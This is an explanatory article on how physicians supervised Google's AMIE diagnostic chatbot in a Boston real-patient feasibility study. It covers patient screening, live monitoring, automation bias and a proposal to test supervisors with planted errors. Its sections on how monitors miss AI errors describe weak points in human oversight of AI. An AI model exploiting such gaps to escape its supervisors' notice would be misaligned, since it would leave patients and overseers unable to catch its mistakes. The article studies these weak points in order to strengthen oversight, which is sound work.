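# Clinician oversight and safety-stopping rules in real-patient trials of diagnostic chatbots

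## Diagnostic chatbots and their first studies with real patients

A diagnostic dialogue agent is an AI system that interviews a patient about their symptoms and then lists the conditions that could explain them, usually with the most likely first. Doctors call this list a differential diagnosis. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind general-purpose chatbots. For several years researchers tested them mainly on actors and written cases, but hospitals have now begun to let them talk to real patients, usually with a clinician involved.

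The most closely supervised of these studies took place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients there completed a conversation with Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) released the results in March 2026 as a preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. The Lancet published the peer-reviewed version that October, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

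### From questionnaire to conversation

The Cornell Medical Index, a 1949 questionnaire that patients completed before seeing the doctor, picked up useful facts that physicians had missed in their own interviews. INTERNIST-I, a program for diagnosing difficult cases in internal medicine, followed in the 1970s, and symptom checkers for the public came much later. Babylon Health's checker, an early example, used a probability model and ran without a clinician. Evaluations found its accuracy uneven, and critics worried about misdiagnosis.

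AMIE chooses each question based on which diagnoses look plausible so far and what information would tell them apart. If a patient with a cough mentions a new blood-pressure tablet, for example, AMIE can ask when they started taking it, even though nobody planned for that answer. A fixed questionnaire, by contrast, asks everyone the same questions or takes them through one of several branches written beforehand.

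A dialogue agent's flexibility makes it attractive but also makes it hard to supervise. Nobody can read its questions or its list of diagnoses for a particular patient in advance, as a doctor can with the items of a questionnaire. Any check on the content of a particular conversation therefore has to happen while it is running or after it ends.

### How AMIE conducts an interview

Google's researchers ran the clinic version of AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, without extra training on medical material. They switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through the study. A set of instructions and a program around the model made it behave like a clinician taking a history. The team revised both after feedback from clinical experts and trial conversations with AI-simulated patients.

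During a conversation, the program keeps running notes that the patient does not see and uses them to write each new message. The notes contain a summary of the patient, the working diagnoses, any missing information and a draft management plan, meaning the tests, treatment and follow-up that might come next.

The conversation has five phases, each with its own instructions. In the intake phase, AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint. In the second phase, it takes a history by asking about the symptoms and relevant background. In the third, diagnostic validation, it asks questions to distinguish between the remaining possible diagnoses and repeats its summary so that the patient can correct it. It delivers its assessment in the fourth phase. The last phase, the wrap-up, is open-ended. The patient can keep asking questions for as long as they want, and AMIE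 sometimes revises its assessment in response to the conversation. Anyone monitoring the patient's safety therefore sees the possible diagnoses late in the chat, and the patient steers much of the conversation after that.

AMIE worked from typed text alone. It had no access to the medical record and could not examine patients or hear their tone of voice.

Days before seeing their doctor, patients saw a list of possible diagnoses, worded tentatively and with disclaimers, as matters to raise at the appointment. If they asked, AMIE also mentioned next steps that the doctor might want to discuss. The doctor received the full transcript and an automatic summary that included the list of diagnoses. The researchers withheld the separate management plan from both patients and doctors and kept it for later evaluation. This removed one route to harm, because nobody could act on a detailed AI treatment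 plan, but patients who asked about next steps could still learn part of a plan, such as a test the doctor might want to order.

### What patient actors cannot show

In Google's earlier studies of AMIE, trained actors played patients from written cases, as in medical school examinations. AMIE matched primary care doctors at diagnosis and in some respects beat them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 study, extended the work to several visits per patient and found AMIE's management plans non-inferior to the doctors' (no worse by more than a set margin). Google still tests new versions in simulation first. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, introduced a version for video consultations that Google had tested only in simulated settings.

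An actor playing a patient is in no danger, and the case writer has already chosen the diagnosis and decided which facts the actor should give when asked. A real patient may leave out the symptom that matters, type slowly and vaguely, be frightened, or get worse during the chat. If an agent advises an actor to wait when the case called for an emergency room, a researcher records an error, whereas the same advice to a sick person can delay treatment. Simulation can therefore measure advice against a known answer, but it does not show how an agent performs when nobody in the conversation knows what the problem is.

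Real patients in the Boston study tended to rate AMIE's conversation lower than actors had in the earlier simulated studies. Their ratings were consistently lower on trust, and fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. The simulations also distorted the comparison with doctors, because the physicians had to consult by text chat, which is not how most of them work.

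### The Boston study, step by step

The study took place in the hospital's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. The practice uses "urgent care" to mean any visit for a new complaint, and clinic staff had already judged that the invited patients did not need emergency care.

Patients signed a consent form online. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient opened the chat on a computer and shared the screen over a video call with a safety supervisor, a physician who followed the conversation live (Brodeur and colleagues use the term "AI supervisor"). Immediately after the chat, the supervisor corrected any errors in a debrief with the patient. The patient then saw a different doctor at the appointment, in person or by video. Eight weeks later, three internists read the patient's record without seeing AMIE's output and agreed on a final diagnosis.

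Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the conversation. Two of them then missed their appointments, which is why press reports, including Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), give the number as 98.

The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 88 of the 98 cases, and at the top of the list in 55. These are good results for a system that could neither examine patients nor read their records, but the final diagnosis is a less reliable standard than it looks. In 52 cases no test had confirmed it. The study team had also arranged for the treating doctors to receive AMIE's list before the visit, so the records that the three internists read were not entirely independent of AMIE. It is hard to tell how strong that influence was. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, doctors reported that they had not had a chance to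 read the transcript or summary.

### What a study of this kind can establish

Brodeur and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, a small early study of whether an intervention can be carried out acceptably, not whether it improves health. The aims include finding out whether the clinic can recruit enough patients, whether patients finish the chat, and whether doctors find the transcript useful. A sample of 100 conversations fits these aims. The researchers based that number on how many patients the clinic sees and on the size of the earlier studies with actors, and did not calculate it to detect a rare harm.

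The study also had a single arm, so every participant talked to AMIE before their clinic visit and there was no comparison group that didn't. In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge that the study cannot quantify any benefit over the clinic's usual way of working. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the doctors' own for the same patients, but they found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

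*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a 2026 review, describes a controlled trial in China in which researchers at two centers randomized 2,138 people to see a specialist with or without first being interviewed by a chatbot named PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it. Because assignment was random, the researchers could attribute the difference to the chatbot. The trial's comparison of reports favored PreA, since the specialists judged its reports against control reports that contained only age and sex. The Boston study had only one arm, so it offers no such comparison for any outcome, including safety.

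### Approval, registration and funding

Research on people in the United States generally needs prior approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board, which weighs the risks to participants against what researchers could learn. The hospital's board, the Committee on Clinical Investigations, approved the protocol. The study excluded patients with a known pregnancy because of constraints from the board.

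The investigators registered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Registration commits researchers to their main outcomes before they know the results, which makes it harder to promote a flattering finding later. Syfrah, a website that reproduces the registry's dates, lists 9 March 2025 for the submission and 2 April 2025 for the start of the study. Another copy of the entry, MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, lists chat terminations first among the primary outcomes. The investigators committed to counting the supervisors' safety interruptions under four predefined categories and publishing the total, whatever it was. The count depends on the supervisors' own judgment, because the physician who decides whether to stop a chat also records the decision.

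The registry entry and the finished paper differ in places. The investigators registered the study as "observational", an odd label for one that gave patients a conversation they would not otherwise have had. They planned to review the records after four weeks but waited eight, which probably made the test of AMIE's diagnoses harder because a missed condition had more time to become apparent. According to the entry, recruitment would continue until the range of diagnoses stopped widening, but Brodeur and colleagues describe a preset limit of 100 completed conversations or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first.

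Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Many of its authors work for Google and may own Alphabet stock, and Adam Rodman, a senior author at the hospital, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. The supervisors were the hospital's physicians, so people outside Google made the safety decisions. Hospital staff also removed identifying details from the transcripts before Google received them for analysis. The study was still not independent of Google, and no outside group has yet repeated it.

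### Three levels of protection

Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare the arrangement to medical training, in which a junior clinician talks to patients while a senior one supervises. The comparison fits the conversation, but the safeguards in Boston began before the chat and extended beyond any single patient. These safeguards worked at three levels, which fail in different ways.

Eligibility rules determine which patients talk to the agent. The Boston study excluded people who needed emergency care and those whose complaint concerned pregnancy or mental health. These rules depend on what the clinic knows beforehand, usually a short description of the reason for the visit, so an inaccurate description can let in a patient who should have been excluded.

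Under the Boston protocol, a physician supervised each chat live but did not approve AMIE's messages before they reached the patient. The physician was to end the chat if any of four criteria applied: danger to the patient or others, distress, possible clinical harm, or the patient's wish to stop. Ending a chat on these grounds is called a safety stop, and the study had none. Such rules depend on the supervisor noticing a problem in time, and a patient may read a harmful message before the supervisor reacts. The number of stops also depends on which patients are admitted, not just on how the chatbot behaves, because supervisors have fewer reasons to step in when a clinic turns away the riskiest patients.

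Study-wide rules determine whether more patients should be recruited. After the first ten patients, the Boston team paused recruitment for a planned safety pause while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. Reading ten transcripts together can reveal that the agent repeatedly fails to ask a question, which a supervisor watching one chat might mistake for a harmless lapse.

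## Which patients are admitted to the study

Admission criteria are the first safety mechanism in any real-patient trial of a diagnostic chatbot, because the chatbot cannot mislead patients who never use it. Excluding high-risk patients lowers the chance of harm during the study, but it also removes cases that would have shown how the chatbot performs when patients are at real risk.

### The Boston criteria

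Brodeur and colleagues invited adults who had booked an urgent-care visit, in person or by video, for a single chief complaint (the main symptom or concern behind the visit). Patients had to already belong to the practice, use its online portal, have English listed as their primary language and have a laptop or desktop computer. The study excluded patients whom clinic triage staff judged to need emergency care, those known to be pregnant and those with a mental-health complaint.

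The triage requirement matters most for safety. A typed chat days before an appointment is the wrong place for someone who needs treatment today.

The pregnancy rule came from the ethics board, but the mental-health rule has a scientific reason. The earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE on psychiatric concerns, so admitting these patients would have meant testing the system on real people before there was any evidence from consultations with actors.

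Patients needed a laptop or desktop for the screen-sharing that let a physician follow the chat, not for the diagnosis itself. The live supervision therefore excluded people who only had a phone.

Brodeur and colleagues don't give reasons for the remaining criteria, but most are easy to guess. A single complaint gives the reviewers one final diagnosis to compare with AMIE's list. An established patient has a chart that the reviewers can read eight weeks later, and the team sent its invitations through the portal. The language rule presumably ensured that patient, chatbot and supervisor could understand each other. It also removed a source of misunderstanding that an ordinary clinic deals with every day.

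The registered criteria differ a little from these. The registry entry that Syfrah (2025) reproduces excludes visits related to pregnancy, while the paper excludes pregnant patients, so a pregnant woman with a sore throat would have qualified only under the entry. The entry also excludes follow-up visits and visits to join the practice. It does not mention the single complaint, the computer or the triage decision.

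### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study period. A research coordinator screened patients every day and sent the eligible ones an information sheet. The team then followed up by phone, and 140 people agreed to take part, about one for every ten visits.

The account of recruitment does not separate patients excluded by the criteria from those who declined or never answered. If the criteria excluded most of the patients who did not take part, the results apply only to a narrow group. If most of them declined, the participants are mainly people who don't mind talking to a chatbot while a doctor watches. The team raised the payment from $25 to $50 midway because recruitment was slow, so reluctance probably played some part.

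Of the 140 patients, 20 never finished the online consent form and six completed it but did not turn up for the chat. The other 114 began a conversation, and 100 completed one. Of the 14 incomplete conversations, seven were due to protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side, five were due to system failures, and two involved patients who turned out to meet an exclusion criterion. Brodeur and colleagues also report that roughly 7% of enrolled patients had device-related problems, so technical problems probably explain most of the first seven.

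A chat that a supervisor had halted would not have counted as complete, so any safety stop would have to be among these 14. None of the listed reasons is a safety stop, although "protocol deviations" is broad enough that it could include one.

The system failures could also be a safety problem in another setting. In Boston, a physician was on the video call and the patient had an appointment within days. Someone using a diagnostic chatbot alone might have neither if the program stops responding just after they report chest pain.

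Two patients then missed their appointments. One was outside Massachusetts at the time of her video visit, so state law did not allow it. The other patient's symptoms had cleared up. Both later followed up with their own doctors, and their charts showed no harm from the missed visit. The analysis covers the remaining 98 patients because the researchers needed the appointment for comparison.

### Two patients whom the screening missed

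Both patients excluded mid-chat wanted to discuss something other than the visit reason listed in their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy and the other a concern about mental health. Screening on the booked reason could not have identified these concerns, which came out only in the conversation with AMIE.

The filter therefore failed for at least 2 of the 114 people who started a chat, a little under 2%. The number of mismatches may be higher, since these two were noticed only because they met an exclusion criterion. A patient who had booked for a cough but wanted to ask about a lump would have stayed in the study.

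Mismatches like these are common in medicine. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* cites a study of 6,722 emergency department patients in which patient and physician gave conflicting accounts of the chief complaint nearly a third of the time. Patients named a median of two symptoms and physicians a median of one. The disagreement shows how much a one-line entry can leave out, though not whose description was better. In another study the paper cites, researchers interviewed 40 patients with complex health needs and 17 primary care physicians, and identified short visits, differing priorities and embarrassment as obstacles to raising a concern. Embarrassment could plausibly explain the two Boston cases, since people may not want to tell a booking clerk about a pregnancy or their mental health.

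Neither case counted as a safety stop, because ineligibility is not one of the protocol's four stopping criteria. A reader who sees only "zero safety stops" would therefore not learn that two patients had brought AMIE a kind of problem the study was meant to exclude. A clinic without a supervisor would need some other way to notice such patients and pass them to a clinician. The paper does not report whether AMIE's questions brought out these concerns or the patients volunteered them, which would matter to a clinic hoping to rely on AMIE to identify them.

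Screening for emergencies has the same weakness, because triage staff also depend on what patients tell them. Someone who reports back pain but doesn't mention new numbness in the groin, a possible sign of pressure on the spinal nerves, may get a routine appointment. Symptoms can also get worse between the booking and the chat.

One simple remedy is to ask again at the start of the chat. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* proposes that the agent check for another concern, either in place of the booked one or in addition to it. The wording of the question probably matters. In an analysis of 302 consultations, patients gave longer descriptions and mentioned more distinct symptoms after a general opening question than after one that asked them to confirm a problem already named. In a study of 224 patients and 20 family physicians, fewer concerns went unaddressed when the physicians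 asked whether there was "something else" than during their baseline visits, and the visits did not get longer.

### How participants differed from the clinic's other patients

People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits. Of the 98 participants, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% gave no age. Even if everyone who gave no age was over 60, only 49% of participants would have been 50 or older, so people over 60 made up a smaller share of the study than of the clinic's urgent-care visits.

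Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the computer requirement probably skewed the sample towards younger people. The supervisors reported that older patients often needed long conversations, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complex histories. A typed interview can miss more in such patients, and a new symptom is more likely to have a serious cause. The participants were closer to the clinic's population in sex and race. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of all urgent-care visits, while White patients made up 49% of participants and 52% of visits.

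The paper also compares the two groups by type of problem. Its table sorts diagnoses, not the complaints that patients booked with, and the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to do the sorting. These are the main rows:

| Type of diagnosis | Study participants | All urgent-care visits |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory, eye, ear, nose and throat | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Skin lesions, rashes and bites | 13.3% | 7.3% |
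| Low back and neck pain | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| Joint pain and injury | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Abdominal and digestive symptoms | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Medication effects and reactions | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| Chest pain and palpitations | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Depression and anxiety | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Metabolic and hormonal conditions | 0% | 6.4% |
| Other (rare or complex) | 8.2% | 20.5% |

Back and neck pain was more than twice as common among participants as among the clinic's patients in general, and skin problems were nearly twice as common. Rare or complex diagnoses were much less common among participants. Chest pain and palpitations, where a missed emergency is a particular worry, were equally common in both groups, but only three participants had either.

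The study counts in the table's full list of categories add up to 89, but the stated total is 98. The nine missing patients could fill the empty metabolic row or bring the rare and complex group close to the clinic's share, but they could not remove the excess of back pain and skin problems, because adding patients to those rows would only increase it.

One participant's diagnosis fell under depression and anxiety, although the study had excluded mental-health complaints. This was not necessarily a screening error, because patients were excluded based on their complaints, before they had a diagnosis. Someone who books a visit for palpitations, for example, can turn out to have anxiety.

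The study by Brodeur and colleagues included no patients who were known to be pregnant, had mental-health complaints, came with several problems or lacked a computer. They describe it as including "all-comers" because it covered both video and office visits, but the term overstates how broad the group was. They are more careful about safety, asking readers to interpret the results in light of the screening. Still, the sample is too small and selected to support their conclusion that conversational AI can be safe for patients with most urgent-care complaints.

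### The chance of meeting no emergency

The study sent no participant to emergency care. With screened patients, that could easily happen because there was no emergency among them to find.

Suppose that 1 in 100 admitted patients had an emergency that triage staff had not recognised. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the study's 100 patients had such an emergency is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At a rate of 1 in 200, the chance is about 61%. Both rates are illustrative, and the Boston study was too small to estimate the real one.

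Good triage makes this problem worse. In another invented example, 1,000 people call a clinic, 50 of them with an emergency. If a study took 100 of these callers at random, the chance that none had an emergency would be about 0.6%. Now suppose that staff catch 45 of the 50 emergencies and send those callers to an emergency room. Five emergencies remain among 955 people, and the chance that a random 100 of them include none rises to about 59%. A clinic that protects its patients well therefore leaves a study with little evidence about what the agent does when triage misses an emergency.

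Enrolling more patients would add few unrecognised emergencies. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, a study would need 299 patients if 1 in 100 had such an emergency, or 598 if 1 in 200 did. The agent could still handle a single emergency correctly by luck.

The Boston study could not show whether AMIE would miss an emergency. Brodeur and colleagues accept that before an agent could assess patients on its own, researchers would need to study it in patients who had not been triaged, with strong safeguards in place. Emergencies would be much more common in such a study, and its supervisors would have to catch the kind that triage staff had kept out of the Boston chats.

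## How a physician watches the conversation and corrects it afterwards

If triage lets an unsuitable patient through, the next safeguard is the physician watching the chat.

### The video call and the shared screen

Seven of the hospital's board-certified internists supervised the chats. If they had shared the 114 chats evenly, each would have supervised about 16 over seven months. Their training covered the criteria for interrupting a chat and the accompanying safety plans.

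Before the chat, the patient filled in a short online survey about their background and attitude to AI. Once the chat started on the shared screen, the supervisor stayed on the video call with their camera and microphone off, reading along and ready to interrupt if the chat met one of the criteria.

The debrief followed on the same call. Brodeur and colleagues instructed supervisors to address any concerns, clarify information and correct errors, including hallucinations (statements the AI had made up). Supervisors also completed a brief survey every time on whether there had been a safety interruption and of what type, so the count of interruptions has no gaps. The count doesn't include errors that didn't lead to an interruption, though. If a supervisor noticed AMIE skip a question about medication and decided that it didn't matter, the transcript may be the only record of the lapse.

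A supervisor watching through the patient's screen also can't see AMIE's running notes, so they might not learn until the assessment phase that AMIE had never considered a blood clot. Showing supervisors the notes could help, but would give them more to read while the chat moves on. Brodeur and colleagues doubt that such material would improve doctors' own diagnoses, because AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation but was unrelated to whether it was right. But a supervisor would only need to glance at the list of conditions in the notes to see that a dangerous one was missing.

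### Correction comes after the patient has read the message

The patient and the supervisor see each message from AMIE at practically the same moment. The supervisor has to read it, decide whether it is dangerous, switch on the microphone and speak, so the patient may finish reading a dangerous message before the supervisor can intervene. Live supervision therefore limits harm through quick reaction and correction rather than advance approval.

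The harm from a delayed correction depends on the message. If AMIE told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, a correction a minute later, or even in the debrief, would prevent nearly all of the harm, because the patient is sitting at a computer with a doctor on the line and will probably not act on the advice before the doctor can speak. If AMIE suggested that a lump could be cancer, the patient would be frightened on reading it, and the supervisor could only put the risk in perspective afterwards.

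The supervisor has more time to correct an omission. If AMIE hasn't asked a patient with a headache about fever or a stiff neck, the supervisor can wait to see whether the question comes, and ask it in the debrief if it doesn't. But nothing on the screen flags the missing question, so the supervisor has to keep track of what they would ask while following AMIE's interview.

The supervisor who watches the chat also conducts the debrief, where they can correct anything they noticed but thought too minor to interrupt for. An error they missed during the chat will usually go uncorrected in the debrief too, unless the patient asks about it.

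### What the supervisors reported

Five of the seven supervisors agreed to be interviewed after the study. Most of the trouble they described came before the first message. Patients had to log in with a username and password made for the study, then allow microphone access and screen-sharing, and some needed a physician to talk them through it. Older patients also typed slowly, which made the chat take longer.

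The supervisors found that conversations needed little intervention once under way, so they mostly observed. They thought AMIE was thorough, praised its follow-up questions and how it steered rambling accounts back to the important details, and generally agreed with its assessment of the case. They compared it to a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, and thought it worked best with clear supervision and better safeguards for high-risk situations.

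They were unsure how accurately AMIE would triage an urgent case. They thought it might worsen a patient's health anxiety by taking their fears too seriously, and that its lists of diagnoses could become too broad in complicated cases. They also warned that patients and clinicians could rely on it too much, and that doctors could anchor, settling on an early suggestion and giving too little weight to later evidence.

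These interviews are useful evidence about the practical burden of supervising but weak evidence about safety. Two supervisors were not interviewed. Some supervisors also sat on the panel that later rated the transcripts, and the panel's members are authors of the paper, so at least some of the people assessing the arrangement had a stake in it. The supervisors' agreement with AMIE is also hard to interpret. AMIE may have been right, or its questions may have shaped the supervisors' view of each case, since they heard only the patients' answers to those questions.

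The supervisor's mostly observational role suggests that AMIE rarely needed help. But it also means that the supervisor spent hours reading competent text while having to stay alert for any message with a problem.

### How well physicians catch an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A Boston supervisor could make either error, by accepting a false reassurance from AMIE or by failing to notice that AMIE never asked about chest pain.

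In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the supervisors' task. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and put errors in four of the drafts. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Three quarters of them nonetheless considered the drafts safe. So physicians can have the confidence in an AI system that the Boston interviews recorded and still often miss its mistakes.

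A larger experiment shows that help from AI can improve doctors' accuracy overall while making them worse at rejecting its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to clinical questions, first unaided and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model was wrong, physicians resisted its advice in 92% of cases without a supporting citation and only 35% with one. A citation also raised the uptake of correct advice from 34% to 77%. The physicians seem to have responded more to signs of reliability than to the content of the answer.

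Experience helps physicians catch wrong AI suggestions, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

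| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, a simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training protected strongly against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but with only 20 residents, that estimate could easily be off. All seven Boston supervisors had finished their training, which suggests they were less prone to this bias. But no chat in the study led to a safety stop, which gave them the equivalent of the ten trust-building mammograms many times over.

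Other results are more encouraging. In a randomized trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in only 12 observations. This was 0.2% of all AI-assisted observations, including the many with no wrong answer to adopt. Automation bias therefore did little damage overall with that system. However, the percentage does not measure how likely a pathologist is to reject a wrong answer, which is what one would want to know about a safety supervisor.

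Human review also improves medical notes drafted by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of such tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the drafts. But these reviewers worked on finished text and could reread a sentence that puzzled them, while a live supervisor has to keep up with the chat. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a single draft. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

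A panel of three other physicians later rated each of AMIE's transcripts, and they too mainly found omissions. Their few unfavorable ratings were all for inadequate history-taking: family history in four cases, past medical history in two and medication history in one. Most of these gaps were probably harmless. The panel considered it acceptable to leave out family history in 43 of the 98 cases. A gap in the medication history is more worrying, since a drug can cause the symptom or make a treatment dangerous.

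Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to see, but the direct evidence is thin. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, reports that some named fluent, plausible answers as a source of bias. Three recalled cases in which a model's output had come close to swaying them strongly, although most of the trainees had seen made-up or contradictory answers before and knew to expect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the effect of fluency as a plausible concern that the studies it found did not test.

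People also seem to defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases their trust in a wrong answer. A supervisor can check AMIE's general medical statements against their own knowledge, but can't easily check its statements about a patient whose record they may not have open.

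None of these experiments reproduces the Boston task. The physicians in them were using AI to do their own work and had a reason to accept a good-enough answer and move on. A safety supervisor knows that their only job is to find problems and gains nothing by agreeing with AMIE, which should improve detection. On the other hand, Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of their drafts and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the later suggestions, whereas dangerous messages from AMIE were presumably much rarer, so a supervisor who had watched fifteen uneventful chats would have little reason to expect trouble in the next one.

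### Planted errors could measure detection

Brodeur and colleagues did not measure what share of AMIE's actual errors their supervisors noticed. They describe continuous monitoring by a physician as a potential "gold standard" for this kind of oversight. It may well be the most careful arrangement available, but without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether a physician stayed silent because the chat was safe or because they missed something.

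Researchers could estimate the rate by planting errors, as Biro and colleagues did, in chats that involve no real patient. They would remove identifying details from old transcripts and alter some of them. In one, AMIE might reassure a patient whose symptoms called for an emergency room. In another, it might leave out a question about a red-flag symptom (one that may signal a condition needing urgent care) or invent a fact about the patient's history. Supervisors would then watch the chats replayed at their original speed, under the same instructions as in the real study, without knowing which had been altered. The researchers would record which errors each supervisor caught, how many seconds they took to react, and how often they interrupted a chat that was fine.

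Reaction time matters because live supervision has a built-in delay. A supervisor who spots a false reassurance after five seconds protects the patient better than one who realizes in the debrief that something was wrong, although both would count as detections. Results would also need to be reported separately for each type of error, because a supervisor might catch nearly every wrong statement but few omissions, and an average would hide that.

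Measuring how often supervisors catch planted errors is difficult because a realistic test requires many chats. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 96 planted errors (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1²), and somewhat more because errors judged by the same supervisor are not independent. If one chat in ten contained an error, supervisors would have to watch about 960 chats. Putting an error in every second chat would cut the number to 192, but supervisors would soon learn to expect errors and would catch a larger share of them than they would in a clinic.

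An easier check was possible in the Boston trial. The panel members who rated the transcripts never rated a chat they had supervised, so researchers could have asked them to list every safety problem they found. Comparing those lists with what the supervisors had noticed live would have given a rough idea of how much the supervisors missed. Instead, the panel scored the quality of the conversation. The comparison would still have missed any error that both the supervisors and the panel overlooked, a problem that planting known errors avoids.

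### How supervision changed the data

Supervision protected the patients, but it also changed what the study measured. Patients knew that a physician was following every word, and people tend to behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this made the chats safer than they would have been without supervision. Patients were probably less inclined to push AMIE, for example by confronting it with something they had read online about their condition, as people at home often do. Such material can make a language model's answers less safe.

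Being watched could also have made some patients less candid about alcohol, sex or missed medication. Or it may have reassured them, since a patient who knows that a doctor will step in can take a worrying suggestion more calmly than one who reads it alone. Without a group that chatted unobserved, nobody can say which of these effects was largest.

Patients rated AMIE only after a debrief in which the supervising physician corrected its errors and answered their questions. A patient who left the chat confused could therefore have cleared up the confusion before rating how well AMIE explained things. The same survey repeated the questions about attitudes to AI, so the improvement in attitudes, one of the study's main findings, was measured after both the chat and the conversation with the physician.

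The corrections can't explain much of this, since supervisors reported making very few, and learning that AMIE had made a mistake might just as easily lower a patient's opinion of it. The talk with a doctor is the more likely influence, because it was a standard part of every session. Patients could still be critical, though. On the four items that both groups rated, they gave AMIE lower marks than the panel physicians, who saw only the transcript.

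Having patients rate AMIE's explanations right after the chat, and again after the supervisor's debrief, would have largely solved the problem, because the difference would have shown how much the debrief contributed. Asking a few questions before the debrief would have left any error uncorrected for another minute or two, which seems acceptable because the supervisor was still on the call and could have skipped them if something was urgent.

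Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, said in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without the close supervision and the debrief afterwards. The objection applies equally to the patients' experience, because someone using AMIE without a supervisor would also lose the debrief.

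### The appointment as a second check

Within five days of the chat, the patient saw a doctor who had not watched it. Unlike the live supervisor, this doctor can examine the patient, look at the record and order tests. The doctor may also notice problems that the supervisor missed during the conversation.

Review after the visit caught at least one problem that had not led to a safety stop. Hits Radio reported that a doctor rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient had become anxious. This was an actual case of the health anxiety that the supervisors had worried about. The review comes late, however, since a patient can spend days worrying before the appointment.

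The check was also incomplete, as the study can confirm that the doctor saw AMIE's output in only 44 of 98 visits. In 16 of the 60 surveys, doctors had not had a chance to read it, and the other 38 visits had no survey. The causes were mostly practical. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it to the doctor, which took time. Some doctors also found it inefficient to receive the material outside their usual time for preparing visits, because they had to review the same patient twice.

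The clinic booked 26 of the 100 patients with a resident, whose plan a senior doctor had to oversee. The study team sent the transcript only to the resident because it could not predict which senior doctor would be available. The senior doctor was therefore less likely than the resident to have seen what AMIE had told the patient.

The appointment can still serve as a check when the doctor hasn't read the transcript. A doctor who hasn't seen AMIE's list can't anchor on it and may well reach the right diagnosis, but won't know to correct a false belief the patient picked up from AMIE unless the patient mentions it. A doctor who has read the transcript can correct the belief, but may also adopt AMIE's mistake. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read the material, the doctor thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did during the visit. The survey did not distinguish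 helpful changes, such as a useful extra question, from harmful ones.

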